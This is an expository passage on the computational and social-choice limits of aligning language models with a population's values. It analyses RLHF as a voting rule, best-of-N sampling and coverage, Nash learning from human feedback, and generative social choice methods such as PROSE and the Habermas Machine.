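The bound is a theorem, but it concerns the worst case, and it is polynomial. It grows in proportion to the number of objectives and the square of the number of agents. Computer scientists would not normally call such a problem intractable unless the number of objectives is enormous, as in the case Nayebi mentions where there are about as many objectives as situations.

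The n² factor matters greatly when the population is large. With five objectives, ε = 0.01 and 100 million people, the formula gives about 3.3 billion bits per person, ignoring constant factors. If the total grew only in proportion to n, the figure would be about 33 bits per person.

The factor of n² is open to some doubt because the proof in the 2025 version adds up the communication needed for agreement separately for each pair of agents, while a single message can help many pairs at once. Suppose 100 people each have a private number and all want to know the total. They form 4,950 pairs, but they can pass a running total along a line and then send the result back, which takes 198 messages. A similar shortcut seems possible in the type of example the proof uses, so the factor needs independent checking.

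A stronger bound, k × n² × (Dν + log(1/ε)), depends on the number of situations, D, and on how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are, ν. If a situation is a prompt of a hundred words, D could be about 10^470. But this bound covers only procedures in which the agents first construct a shared set of initial beliefs in a particular way, and in which no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too sharply. Other procedures might avoid the dependence on D.

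Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, using on the order of k × n² × D + k³n⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For ten agents, five objectives and ε = δ = 0.1, the second term alone is about 10^13 messages, while the general lower bound is about 1,700 bits. The amount of communication actually needed could be anywhere in between.

The theorem has limited bearing on combining a population's values, because few collective decisions require everyone to reach the same expectations. The thirteen voters who elected Peter did not have to convince one another. If an AI system only has to follow the result of a vote, the difficulty of reaching complete agreement doesn't matter.

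### The claimed trilemma

A second paper would support the argument about AI systems more directly if its main claim were proved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that a reward model, fitted to these comparisons, scores highly. They claim that no such system can have all three of the following properties:

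- **Representativeness:** the estimated value of the system's behaviour is within ε of its average value to the population.
- **Tractability:** the amounts of data and computation are polynomial.
- **Robustness:** when something disturbs the system, such as manipulated data or a change in its use, its average value stays above a minimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

According to Sahoo and colleagues, achieving both representativeness and robustness takes at least on the order of

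κ × 2^d / (ε² n δ)

operations, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context and n is the size of the population. Each additional dimension doubles the cost, so the size of the space drives this bound.

The population n is in the denominator, so the task takes fewer operations as the population grows. With d = 50, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.001 and κ = 1, the formula gives about 10^16 operations for a million people, or 130 days at a billion operations per second. For eight billion people it gives about 1.4 × 10^12, or 23 minutes. Yet the paper's abstract describes scaling to diverse populations as computationally intractable. Elsewhere, Sahoo and colleagues give a sample requirement that is proportional to the population and call it exponential.

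Sahoo and colleagues do not prove the formula. They never define κ, they label their statement of the trilemma "informal", and they call their arguments "complexity sketches". Yet in the abstract they present the exponential scaling as proved.

The definition of representativeness also makes it much easier to achieve than Sahoo and colleagues suggest, because it requires only an accurate estimate of an average. If values lie between 0 and 1, about 18,400 random people are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, as in the earlier sampling calculation, whereas Sahoo and colleagues say that true global representation takes 10 million to 100 million samples. A system that everyone hates would count as representative if its developers estimated its unpopularity correctly, and so would one that serves the majority well and a minority terribly.

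Robustness could still require exponential computation time, since finding the worst of 2^d possible disturbances can be hard if they have no useful structure. But this search would be over disturbances, and it could take just as long if the system served a single person.

Sahoo and colleagues also criticise developers for relying on about a thousand annotators, mostly from Western, educated and rich populations. This criticism doesn't depend on the formula, and the remedy is to recruit different people, not to use more computing power.

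## Learning a score for model outputs and searching with it

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 answers of 100 tokens. If eight billion people each read one answer a second for a century, they would read about 2.5 × 10^19 of them. No ballot can list this many alternatives, so developers learn a score from people's judgments of a few answers and then search for answers that score highly. This approach can fail because there is too little computing power, because there are too few good human judgments, or because the model that proposes the answers almost never produces a good one.

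### Training from human feedback as a vote

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then tune the language model to score highly. The reward model is a function r that gives any answer a score. The usual fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer z depends only on the gap between their scores:

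P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developers choose the scores that minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

A comparison adds 0.13 to this sum if the winner scores 2 points more than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points less.

Tuning then replaces the base model's probabilities with new ones, π, that maximise

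(average of r(y) over answers y drawn from π) − (1/β) × KL(π, base).

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/base(y)) over answers drawn from the tuned model. It is zero if the tuned model is identical to the base model and grows as the tuned model drifts away. A larger β allows more drift. The best solution multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(βr(y)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

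Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and 75% of people prefer the one that the base model gives only 10% of the time. The fitted gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Tuning raises the probability of the preferred answer to 25% with β = 1 and to 96% with β = 5.

The sum that developers minimise has one term per comparison, so the computation needed for fitting grows with the number of comparisons, whoever made them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters and two answers of 100 tokens, that is about 8 × 10^12 operations per comparison. A chip that performs 10^14 operations a second would need about 2.3 hours for 100,000 comparisons. The supply of human judgments is a much tighter limit than computing power. A thousand such chips could process a billion comparisons in about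 a day, but people would need nearly three million hours to make them, at ten seconds each.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

When people disagree, fitting a single score means combining their opinions by some rule. Halpern and colleagues identify the rule for an idealised case in which developers know exactly what share of people prefers each answer to each other answer, and can give each answer any score. The best-fitting scores then rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a random person prefers it to an answer drawn at random from those that people compare.

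The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the derivative of the sum with respect to each answer's score is zero. This means that the average win rate the model predicts for each answer equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted win rate of an answer with score t is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−(t − r(z)))) over the answers z it could face. This average rises with t and is the same function for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher fitted score. Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments already contains the equation that sets predicted and actual win rates equal.

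In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) illustrate the consequence with five people choosing a colour. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins under Borda with 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five put blue first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these preferences gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

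| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The fit matches every colour's average win rate (70% for red, 60% for blue and 20% for green) but gets the contest between red and blue wrong. More data would not fix this, because the fit already uses the exact shares.

Whether red is the wrong choice is debatable. Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, so it is a reasonable way to find a compromise, but critics say it rewards bland answers. Developers often record only the majority's verdict on each pair before they fit the scores, without presenting this as a choice of rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the rule into Copeland's, under which blue wins.

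### Near-duplicate answers

Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two. Everyone ranks green directly below red, just as they might rank a copy of red with a typo in it. Adding a slightly worse copy of a losing answer can therefore make the original win.

Language models often produce near-copies, because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B to answer A, 80% prefer A to C, and 65% prefer B to C. Suppose also that the model writes C in nine wordings that people find equally good.

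| | Average win rate with one version of C | Average win rate with nine versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 60% | 76% |
| **B** | 62.5% | 64.5% |

B scores higher than A when C appears once, but A scores higher when C appears nine times, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The ranking of A and B depends on how often the model happened to repeat an unpopular answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues. It represents each answer as a point in space and weights it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Nine wordings of C then share roughly the weight that one would have had, and B wins again. The remedy comes with a proof that adding a near-copy barely changes the scores, but the proof assumes that nearly identical answers get nearly identical votes, so it doesn't cover the typo if everyone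 notices it. Someone also has to decide what counts as close, because two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" have nearly the same text but give opposite advice.

### Scoring answers that nobody has judged

In practice, a reward model cannot learn a separate score for each of 10^470 answers. It calculates all scores from the same parameters, so a comparison between two cooking tips can affect the score of an answer about tax law. This lets the model use a few hundred thousand comparisons to score the remaining answers, but it can also mean that the Borda result no longer holds.

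For example, suppose three answers have one, two and ten sentences, and everyone likes the two-sentence answer best and the ten-sentence answer least. If the score must be a fixed weight times the number of sentences, the best-fitting weight is negative, because the ten-sentence answer loses both its comparisons. The one-sentence answer then scores highest, even though everyone prefers the two-sentence answer.

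A second feature would solve this particular case. But Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 theorem that covers reward models linear in a set of features and a wide class of fitting methods, including Bradley-Terry. Under these conditions, there is always some set of answers and some population that produce a failure of this kind. Later work extended the theorem to richer reward models. The failure comes from the form of the function, so neither more people nor more computing would help. The theorem doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice, and complete agreement on a pair is rare anyway.

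Virtual democracy was an early attempt to vote on alternatives that nobody had listed in advance, and it kept a separate model of each voter. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues tested it in 2018 with data from 1.3 million people who had used the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their method described each outcome by features, such as who would die, and used each person's choices to estimate the weight that person gave each feature. It then averaged the weights into a single model. In a new dilemma, the car would choose the outcome these voters would be expected to elect. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, many common voting rules would pick the outcome with the highest average utility, so the car would not need to simulate 1.3 million ballots.

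As with other linear utilities, averaging the weights takes little compute, and one comparison per person can be enough to learn the average if designers can choose the questions freely. The search is also easy for a car about to crash, because it has only a few options and the system can score them all. A language model, however, has to find a good answer among 10^470 possible answers before scoring it.

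### Searching by sampling

The simplest search is best-of-N sampling. The base model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If the base model produces a good answer with probability p, it takes 1/p draws on average to get one, and the chance that N draws include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Total base probability of good answers | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one |
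|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10^470 | 3 × 10^470 |

In the last row, the model picks every token at random and only one answer is acceptable. The computation a search needs depends on how much probability the base model already gives to good answers, which researchers call its coverage. The number of possible answers cannot explain the differences in computation, because it is the same in all four rows.

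The search becomes hard when good answers are rare as a group, however improbable each one is. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10^−30, but there may be so many good answers that half of all draws are good. If only one draw in a million is good, finding a good answer takes a million draws on average. At a hundred draws a second, that takes 2.8 hours, and the system has to repeat the search for every new prompt.

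Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a general measure. They compare the model with a target that always gives good answers, and measure how often the model gives the target's answer a probability at least N times lower than the target does. Suppose a model finds the right answer one time in ten on 90% of prompts, and one time in a million on the rest. For N = 100 the measure is 10%, because the model's probability is more than 100 times too low only on the hard prompts. They prove that best-of-N falls short of the target by this same share, up to constant factors.

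Coverage comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Chen and colleagues show that this training tends to produce good coverage if the text contains good answers often enough. But better average prediction doesn't guarantee better coverage. In their experiments with a reasoning task on networks, the model's average prediction kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse.

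### Can a cleverer method avoid the draws?

A better algorithm might find rare answers without so much sampling. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit on this. They consider methods that can sample answers from the base model, or from any tuned version of it, and can ask for the reward of any answer they have sampled. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the ideal tuned model raises any answer's probability above its base probability. In the worst case, a method needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient, unless it asks for the reward of at least an eighth of all possible answers. (The coefficient enters in full only if there are enough features and the tuned model may drift far enough.)

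The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good answer. The method can sample from the base model until it finds the answer, or it can search the possible settings of the tuned model, but the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of features.

The penalty for drifting from the base model also limits what tuning can achieve. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the ideal tuned model can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most e^(βR). With βR = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so an answer with a base probability of one in a million can reach at most 2.2%.

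Foster and colleagues point out that the number of human judgments, by contrast, can remain polynomial in the number of features even if coverage is very poor. Their method, SpannerSampling, uses more computation to reduce the number of judgments. It samples many pairs of answers but queries rewards only for pairs whose difference in features is unlike those already queried, so the number of queries stays bounded however many pairs it samples. It then fits a reward model and uses further sampling to explore what the queries missed. Its total number of samples is polynomial in the coverage coefficient and the other quantities, so good coverage is sufficient for an efficient search as well as necessary in the worst case.

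These results assume a reward that is linear in known features, and the lower bound applies only to methods that access the model through sampling. Within those limits, they show that the number of answers needed from people can stay small while the computation grows enormously because of the base model.

### When more draws make the answer worse

Best-of-N also relies on the reward model being accurate on the answers it ranks highest. Suppose one answer in ten is good, and one in a thousand is bad but gets the top score from the reward model.

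| Draws | Chance of at least one good answer | Chance of at least one misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The system works well with fifty draws, but with 10,000 it nearly always returns a misleading answer. The problem is worse when good answers are rare, because making a million draws to find a one-in-a-million answer would also produce about a thousand misleading ones.

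Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen in general. Best-of-N can fall short of the best achievable reward by about ε√N, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers. In their experiments on a set of school maths problems, accuracy first rose with the number of draws and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

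Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, picks one of the sampled answers at random, favouring high scores, but limits the factor by which any answer's probability can rise. If the limit is 20, an answer with a base probability of one in a thousand is returned at most 2% of the time, however many samples the system draws. Huang and colleagues prove that extra computation never lowers the method's quality below a guaranteed level.

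No method can fully compensate for a bad reward model. Let ε be the reward model's typical error, and let C be a version of the coverage coefficient that averages over the target's answers. Huang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, every method falls short by at least ¼ × ε√C, even with unlimited computing. If C is a million and rewards range from 0 to 1, keeping the shortfall below 0.1 requires ε to be below 0.0004. Poor coverage therefore increases the need for accurate human judgments as well as for computation.

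### Rewarding each step

Best-of-N repeats the search for every prompt, whereas training does it in advance. But reinforcement learning also starts by sampling from the model, so it needs some of those samples to succeed. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how many successes it needs by training models to produce a particular film quotation. The reward was 1 if the output contained the quotation and 0 if it didn't, with a penalty for rambling.

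Alibaba's Qwen2-7B started with a probability of about 3.5% of producing the quotation. It made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the quotation. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed. A probability of 0.5% still means one success in 200 attempts, so Qwen3-1.7B's failure probably depended on how many outputs the training sampled, and the two models also differed in size. The experiment shows that low coverage can stop this kind of training but doesn't establish a general threshold.

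A more informative reward can remove the obstacle. Clay and colleagues rewarded outputs for getting closer to the quotation, measured by the number of single-character edits still needed. Training could then succeed even from a negligible starting probability.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how large the difference can be in a simplified model where each prompt has one correct answer and training adjusts only the network's last layer. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of rewards training needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model is no better than random on a prompt, then in the worst case this number grows exponentially with the length of the answer. If a checker tests after every token whether the answer is still correct, the number grows only in proportion to the answer's length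 times the vocabulary size.

| Feedback | Checks for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, ignoring other factors |
|---|---|
| After the whole answer | up to about 10^470 |
| After each token | up to 5 million |

The search is like opening a combination lock. If each wheel clicks in the right position, a thief can solve the wheels one by one, but if the lock only opens when every wheel is right, the thief has to try whole combinations. The number of possible answers is the same in both cases, so a huge set of alternatives doesn't necessarily make the search hard.

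Foster and colleagues also show that exploring step by step can replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single tokens, which is much easier to achieve. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that the limit depends on how a method is allowed to use the model, so it doesn't apply to all training.

Rewarding each step requires extra feedback, and it can be difficult to find someone who can give it. A program can check each line of a calculation, but if the aim is to reflect people's values, a person has to judge unfinished advice without knowing how it will end. Step-by-step rewards would then reduce the computation by having people make more judgments, and harder ones.

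### Choosing without a single score

A single score ranks the answers in one order even when majority preferences form a cycle. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965, avoid this by assigning probabilities to the answers instead of choosing one winner. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it by average majority margin when one answer is drawn from each.

The thirteen voters with the majority cycle prefer Peter to Paul by a margin of 3, Paul to James by 5 and James to Peter by 1. Their maximal lottery elects Peter with probability 5/9, James with 3/9 and Paul with 1/9. Against Peter, the lottery loses by 3 when it draws Paul and wins by 1 when it draws James, so the average margin is −3 × 1/9 + 1 × 3/9 = 0. The averages against Paul and James are also zero. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery elects it with probability 1, so the five people choosing a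 colour would get blue, with or without green. Exact copies of an alternative don't change the outcome for the others, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however similar they are.

Finding a maximal lottery from the margin matrix means solving a linear programme with one variable and one inequality for each alternative, which takes polynomial time. As with River or Schulze, the number of voters no longer matters after the tally.

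Another method is to let the lottery play against itself:

1. Start with equal probabilities for all m alternatives.
2. Calculate what share of people would prefer each alternative to a random draw from the current lottery.
3. Raise the probabilities of alternatives with a high share, lower the others, and repeat.
4. After T rounds, average the lotteries from all the rounds.

With a suitable step size, a standard result in game theory guarantees that no alternative beats the average lottery with a probability of more than

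½ + √(ln m / (2T)).

Bringing the excess down to one percentage point takes about 11,500 rounds with ten alternatives, about 69,000 with a million, and about 5.4 million with 10^470. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of alternatives, but each round has to update the probability of every alternative, which is impossible with 10^470 of them.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model as the lottery. Developers train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They then use it to compare the language model's answers with those of its current or earlier versions, and train the language model to make the winning answers more likely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal end point is a maximal lottery. As in ordinary training from feedback, developers usually add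 a penalty for moving away from the base model. Munos and colleagues proved that with this penalty, one version of the method approaches its end point at a rate proportional to 1/T, and faster if the penalty is stronger. The proof assumes exact updates to every answer's probability, which training a neural network on samples can only approximate.

Average welfare provides another argument for Nash learning. Suppose people follow the Bradley-Terry model, where η measures how reliably they pick the answer that is better for them. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, the best possible average reward can be up to about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves. No rule that sees one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a better ratio. For a single fitted score with no penalty for drift, the worst-case ratio is at least about η, or twice as large.

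Nash learning still has to find answers by sampling. If the language model has a one in 10^12 chance of writing an excellent answer, and that chance stays as low while training samples ten million answers, the probability that the excellent answer is ever compared with another is about one in 100,000. In theory, no possible answer can beat the end point of Nash learning, but training can only test it against answers that the model writes.

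## Generating alternatives on demand

Training by human feedback searches for answers that people in general would like. A language model can also write alternatives during the decision, after reading what the participants think. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) develops a method for this. Participants describe their views on a policy question in their own words, and the process returns a slate of k statements that represents the whole group. The alternatives include every statement anyone could write on the topic, so the method works without a full list of them.

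### Two queries and a slate

The process learns about statements and preferences through two types of query:

- A **discriminative query** takes a person and a statement, and returns the rating that the person would give the statement.
- A **generative query** takes a group of people and a number r. Out of all possible statements, it returns the one whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

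Suppose six people are discussing cars in a town centre, and only three statements are possible. The numbers, from 0 to 6, show how well each statement captures each person's view.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban cars** | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ban cars at weekends** | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Allow cars** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

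With r = 6, the generative query compares alternatives by their lowest rating and returns the weekend ban. With r = 3, it returns "allow cars", whose third-highest rating is 5.

Each statement on the slate should represent n/k people. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Send a generative query with r = n/k for everyone who does not yet have a statement.
2. Add the statement it returns to the slate.
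3. Use discriminative queries to predict how these people would rate it, and assign it to the n/k people with the highest ratings.
4. Repeat with the remaining people until the slate has k statements.

For a slate of two, the algorithm first picks "allow cars" and assigns it to persons 4, 5 and 6. Among the other three people, the lowest rating is 4 for the weekend ban and 2 for the full ban, so the algorithm picks the weekend ban second. Persons 1 and 2 both prefer a full ban, but two people are too few to deserve their own statement.

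Fish and colleagues prove that the slate satisfies **balanced justified representation**, a stricter version of the justified representation condition for committees. It rules out any group of at least n/k people who would all rate some statement at θ or higher but all rate their assigned statement below θ.

To see why, suppose such a group existed, and consider the round in which one of its members first received a statement. The whole group was still available, so the generative query could have returned the statement they all rate at θ or higher. The statement it returned must therefore have had an n/k-th highest rating of at least θ. Everyone assigned to that statement rates it at θ or higher, and this includes the group member who received it, so we have a contradiction.

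To produce k statements for n people, the process takes k generative queries and about n(k + 1)/2 discriminative ones. Five statements therefore take 5 generative queries for any number of people, and about 300 discriminative queries for 100 people or 300 million for 100 million people. Neither count depends on the number of possible statements, although the guarantee covers all of them.

The number of possible statements doesn't appear in the result because the proof assumes that a generative query finds the best statement in one step. Answering that query by checking all 10^470 statements would take 10^472 predictions for a hundred people, one per person for each statement. A language model writes a few drafts instead, but whether one of them is good depends on how well the model covers the possible statements.

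### Fitting the voters into a query

The number of voters also matters, because a generative query has to include everyone's opinions. Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose 128,000-token limit leaves room for about 430 people at 300 tokens each.

Smaller queries can be much less powerful. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query can cover at most an eighth of the population, any process that guarantees representation needs at least

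(2/k) × e^(n/(12k))

of them in the worst case. For five statements, that is about 7 million queries for a thousand people and 10^72 for ten thousand. The number of voters drives this bound, but the proof also needs an enormous number of statements, because it gives every small group a statement that nobody else likes. Real opinions are unlikely to be like that.

If opinions have more structure, a random sample of people is enough for each generative query. The sample size must be proportional to k⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where δ is the permitted chance of failure and d measures how freely statements can divide people. d is the size of the largest group in which, for every subset, there is a statement that exactly those members rate above some threshold. If opinions vary along three scales and people prefer statements close to their own position, d is 4.

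This formula doesn't include the population size n, and it depends on the number of possible statements at most through that number's logarithm. For statements of 100 words from a vocabulary of a million, d is at most about 2,000. The samples are still large, however. With five statements, d = 4 and δ = one in a million, the formula gives about 12,000 people, multiplied by a constant that Fish and colleagues don't specify. A smaller sample may work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

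### The abortion survey

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to write about their views on abortion and to rate how well each of five example statements captured those views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). To test the discriminative query, the researchers hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o predict it from the person's other answers. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 87% of the time.

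The generative query was harder to build. GPT-4o was poor at working out which people might agree, so a clustering program formed the groups and GPT-4o only wrote a statement for each. The system then kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five final statements supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated all five, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

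| | Slate from the algorithm | Slate from a single GPT-4o prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People rating it 5 or 6 | 84 | 78 |
| People rating it below 3 | 1 | 3 |

The single prompt, which contained all the participants' written answers, did nearly as well as the algorithm, so the algorithm added little here. Choosing the assignment after seeing the ratings also raised both averages.

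The researchers then used the statements in each slate to test whether the other slate was unfair. A slate would fail if 20 people all preferred the same missing statement in the required sense. The largest such group was 5 people for the algorithm's slate and 9 for the other. This is encouraging, but it tests each slate against only five of the possible statements.

### When the queries are only approximately right

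The original proof requires perfect queries. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) allows for four kinds of error. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit for the whole slate, so a group's share of the population determines how many words it can claim.

| Error | What can go wrong | How the guarantee weakens |
|---|---|---|
| β | Predicted ratings are off by up to β | It ignores a further 2β points of dissatisfaction |
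| δ | Supporters rate the generated statement up to δ points lower than they would the best one | It ignores a further δ points |
| γ | The generated statement has only a share γ of the best possible support | A group must be 1/γ times as large |
| μ | The query overlooks statements longer than a share μ of the permitted length | A group must be 1/μ times as large |

Suppose 100 people share a slate of five equally long statements, with β = δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 1. The guarantee now covers groups of 25 instead of 20, and only if their assigned statements fall more than three points short of the threshold θ. On a scale from 1 to 6, a group that would rate a missing statement 6 is covered only if all its members rate their assigned statements 2 or lower.

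Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with equally inaccurate queries can improve on 2β + δ, and that the increase in group size is close to the best possible for slates with many statements. The guarantee weakens gradually, but it can disappear. In a population of 100, for example, a γ of 0.1 raises the required group size from 20 to 200, so no group is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

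Their system, PROSE, uses GPT-4o for both queries. They tried it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 participants in an online consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates had a limit of about 160 words. The comparison below is between PROSE and a single prompt that included everyone's comments.

| | Average rating (1–6), PROSE | Average rating, single prompt | Violations, PROSE | Violations, single prompt |
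|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, balanced reviews | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme reviews | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

The last two columns give the share of 100 test statements that broke the exact guarantee. PROSE also had higher average ratings than three other baselines on all four datasets, although two of the differences for the obesity drug were not statistically significant.

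This is weaker evidence than the abortion survey, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings and none of the original reviewers or residents saw the slates. The test statements also came from PROSE's drafts, so they could not reveal an opinion that PROSE had missed altogether. Each run took 31 to 65 minutes and used up to 25 million input tokens, for at most 80 people.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, looks for a single statement that a group can support. It uses people's rankings as well as predicted ones. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe how it chooses:

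1. Participants write down their opinions, and a language model drafts 16 group statements.
2. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
3. The system repeats this until it has four winners.
4. The participants rank these four, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement.

Participants then write critiques, which the model uses to redraft the statement. People rank only four statements, although the system has drafted 64.

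*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants in a large UK study preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators more than 56% of the time. Groups that used the system also moved closer together in their views.

Some later projects replace the participants with models. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) has a mediator draft statements for simulated lawmakers, whose positions follow the real lawmakers' recorded votes. *Habermolt* (2026) gives people AI representatives, because a faster mediator doesn't reduce the time participants spend reading and replying. Neither approach tests whether people themselves would accept the result.

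Chooi and colleagues object to the Schulze method because it can let a slim majority override a minority. They propose letting a group block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the model's output to that statement. A group with 30% of the voters would have to agree on more than 70% of the output, plus a small tolerance ε. The statements that no group can block form the ε-proportional veto core.

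They also ask whether 16 drafts are enough. At least a share ε of the model's output is always in the core, so with ε = 0.1, 16 random drafts include a suitable statement with a probability of at least 81%. Identifying that statement is harder. Their method draws a large set of statements and has randomly chosen voters strike out their least favourite, one at a time, until one remains. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements and 58 million pairwise comparisons. Neither number depends on the size of the population or the number of possible statements, but a small group of people could not make that many comparisons without a model predicting their answers.

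### Statements that the model never writes

The veto core measures statements against the model's own output. Suppose 30 of 100 residents want a night bus, but every draft reduces this to "better public transport". The night bus can't win under any voting rule, because the margin matrix has no row for it. The 30 residents can't use the night bus to block another statement either, because the model never generates it. The guarantee by Fish and colleagues does cover the night bus, but only if the generative query can find it.

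Critics can therefore argue that these methods leave the hard part of the search to a language model, and that voting cannot restore alternatives the model omits. Some evidence supports this concern. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that language models under-represent minority views when summarising deliberations. Halpern and colleagues report that tuning a model towards a learned reward can make this worse by narrowing its range of answers and amplifying majority views. In simulations by Chooi and colleagues, statements written by a language model were usually good common ground, but noticeably less so when the model was poorly matched to the population.

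Ballots have long left out options that voters might want. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could not choose any of the intermediate options. A language model that drafts new compromises could make such omissions less common. The fair comparison is with whoever would otherwise write the ballot, and the 56% result suggests that a model can match human mediators.

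Researchers can respond to the objection by auditing the queries. They can test predicted ratings against real ones, as in the abortion survey, and compare generated statements with those that participants wrote. In 1,000 random groups of four participants, a generated statement had a higher minimum rating than all four of the participants' own statements 61% of the time, and the best of four generated statements did so 79% of the time. But these ratings were predicted, so an error in the discriminative query could hide an error in the generative one. As Fish and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the best possible statement, so γ is unknown and an audit can't measure how far the model falls short of the best.

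Participants can also propose statements. Fish and colleagues suggest letting people vote on one another's statements as well as on the generated slate, and adopting the slate only if none of the participants' statements reveals a violation. If one does, officials can run the process again or choose a fair slate from the statements people have voted on. If a resident proposes "run a night bus", the other 29 can vote for it even if the model summarised their views badly.

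This check again takes up participants' time. If everyone judges everyone else's statement at ten seconds each, a hundred participants need about 17 minutes each, while 10,000 need 28 hours each. Showing each statement to a random sample would reduce the work but could miss a group only just large enough to object. The Habermas Machine's critiques are quicker, since a participant can write that a statement leaves out the night bus, but what happens to the complaint still depends on the model.

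Instead of using generated statements, officials could choose a slate from the participants' own ideas, a problem that *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes. The number of alternatives is then at most the number of ideas people submit, and the usual committee rules apply. But this gives up the chance that a model will write a compromise nobody has proposed. Checking a generated slate against participants' statements keeps that chance, although it can't reveal a better compromise that neither the model nor any participant has written.
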